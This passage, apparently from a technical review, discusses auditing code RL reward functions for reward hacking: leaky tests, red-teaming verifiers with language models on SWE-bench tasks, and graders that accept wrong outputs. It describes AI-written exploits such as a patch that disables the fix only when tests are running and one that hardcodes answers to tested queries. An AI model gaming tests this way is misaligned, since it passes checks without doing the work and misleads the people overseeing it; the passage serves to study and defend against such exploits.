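The audit predicted well where the errors would be. A problem's leakiness had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of its rewarded programs that failed the larger set. On problems the audit had flagged, 45.9% of rewarded programs failed the larger set, compared with 2.1% on the rest.

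The leaky tests did almost no measurable harm. They inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but the two copies differed by only 0.20 points on held-out problems. The upper limit of the margin of error was 0.75 points, half the threshold the researchers had set for harm. On the held-out problems with leaky tests, the first copy did 1.6 points worse, but in a second model family the corresponding copy did 1.4 points better.

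The share of rewarded programs that failed the larger set did not grow during training either, and the untrained models already made the same kinds of mistake. The share probably did not grow because a bug that gets past one problem's tests does not help on the next, whereas the word "python" earned a reward on every prompt. Runs of 800 steps with two other small models also showed no growth, although one of these experiments could easily have missed a modest rise. Results could differ for larger models and longer tasks.

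The inflated reward still matters when choosing a reward function, because a designer who compared the two versions by training score would think the leaky tests had produced a much better model.

### Attacking the tests with a language model

A designer can also ask a capable model to write wrong solutions that pass the verifier. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) did this for 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents fix bugs in real software. Claude Sonnet 4 saw the tests and part of the correct fix, and tried to write code changes that would pass the tests without fixing the bug.

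Rajan first reported that about 28.5% of the tasks accepted a wrong patch, and *Checking the Checkers* still cites that figure. Rajan's revised figure is 22.4%, because on three of the 14 tasks originally counted, the only patches that passed were the correct fix. When Rajan hid the correct fix from a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, 31% of the passing "exploits" matched it. An audit that counts every passing patch as an exploit will therefore overstate the tests' weaknesses.

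The rate also depends heavily on the attacker:

| Attacker | Tasks accepting a patch that behaves differently from the correct fix | Tasks where the difference shows in a case the bug report describes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, correct fix hidden | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The last column is the safer measure, because a patch that behaves differently elsewhere may be a valid alternative. Some patches were plainly exploits, including one that disabled the fix only when it detected that the tests were running.

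Repairing the tests was harder than finding their weaknesses. When a language model wrote new tests to block the exploits, 61.9% of those tests rejected the correct fix. Another model judged that the new tests had repaired seven of eight tasks, but running the tests confirmed only one repair. A designer who adds tests should run each one on a correct result as well as on the exploit it is meant to catch.

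Such holes can remain even after careful repair. Rajan also attacked SWE-bench Pro V2, which Dan and colleagues had spent 404 hours repairing, and found exploits on 23 of 100 sampled tasks. One patch was supposed to rewrite database queries but just stored the answers to the 16 queries that the tests used.

### Exploits missing from the audit

An audit can't find an exploit that none of its prepared results uses. Suppose the corridor designer audits the entry bonus with two agents, one that walks to the goal and one that stands still. The bonus gives them 6 and 0, which is the correct order, so the selection error is 0. If the designer adds an agent that loops, it earns 10 and outranks the one that reaches the goal. The agents differ in true quality in two of the pairs, and the bonus ranks one of those pairs wrongly, so the selection error is 0.5. But the designer must already know about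 the exploit to think of adding the looping agent.

Sampling and attacks depend less on the designer's imagination, but they still miss weaknesses. In the leaky-test experiment, programs written during training revealed errors on 74 problems where the first audit had found none, because the audit had too few samples. If four programs pass and none is wrong, the true error rate could still be as high as 60%. With 100 correct programs, it could still be about 3.6%, and training can reinforce an exploit much rarer than that if it works on every prompt.

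Different audits also find different flaws. Rajan had an agent attack 61 scientific tasks for up to an hour each, and it never got a wrong result past a grader. Rajan then corrupted the correct outputs for 40 tasks by adding noise, rescaling them or replacing numbers with invalid values. Five graders accepted clearly wrong outputs, and the attacks had found none of these weaknesses. One grader checked only the number of rows and the lowest value in each table, so it gave full marks even when the locations it was supposed to check were not numbers.

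A renaming check like the one Helff and colleagues used can't fill these gaps, and neither can the training logs alone, so the designer has to keep checking the policy's own results against outside evidence during training. An attacker in Rajan's main audit proposed at most three patches per task, while a policy in training may make thousands of attempts.
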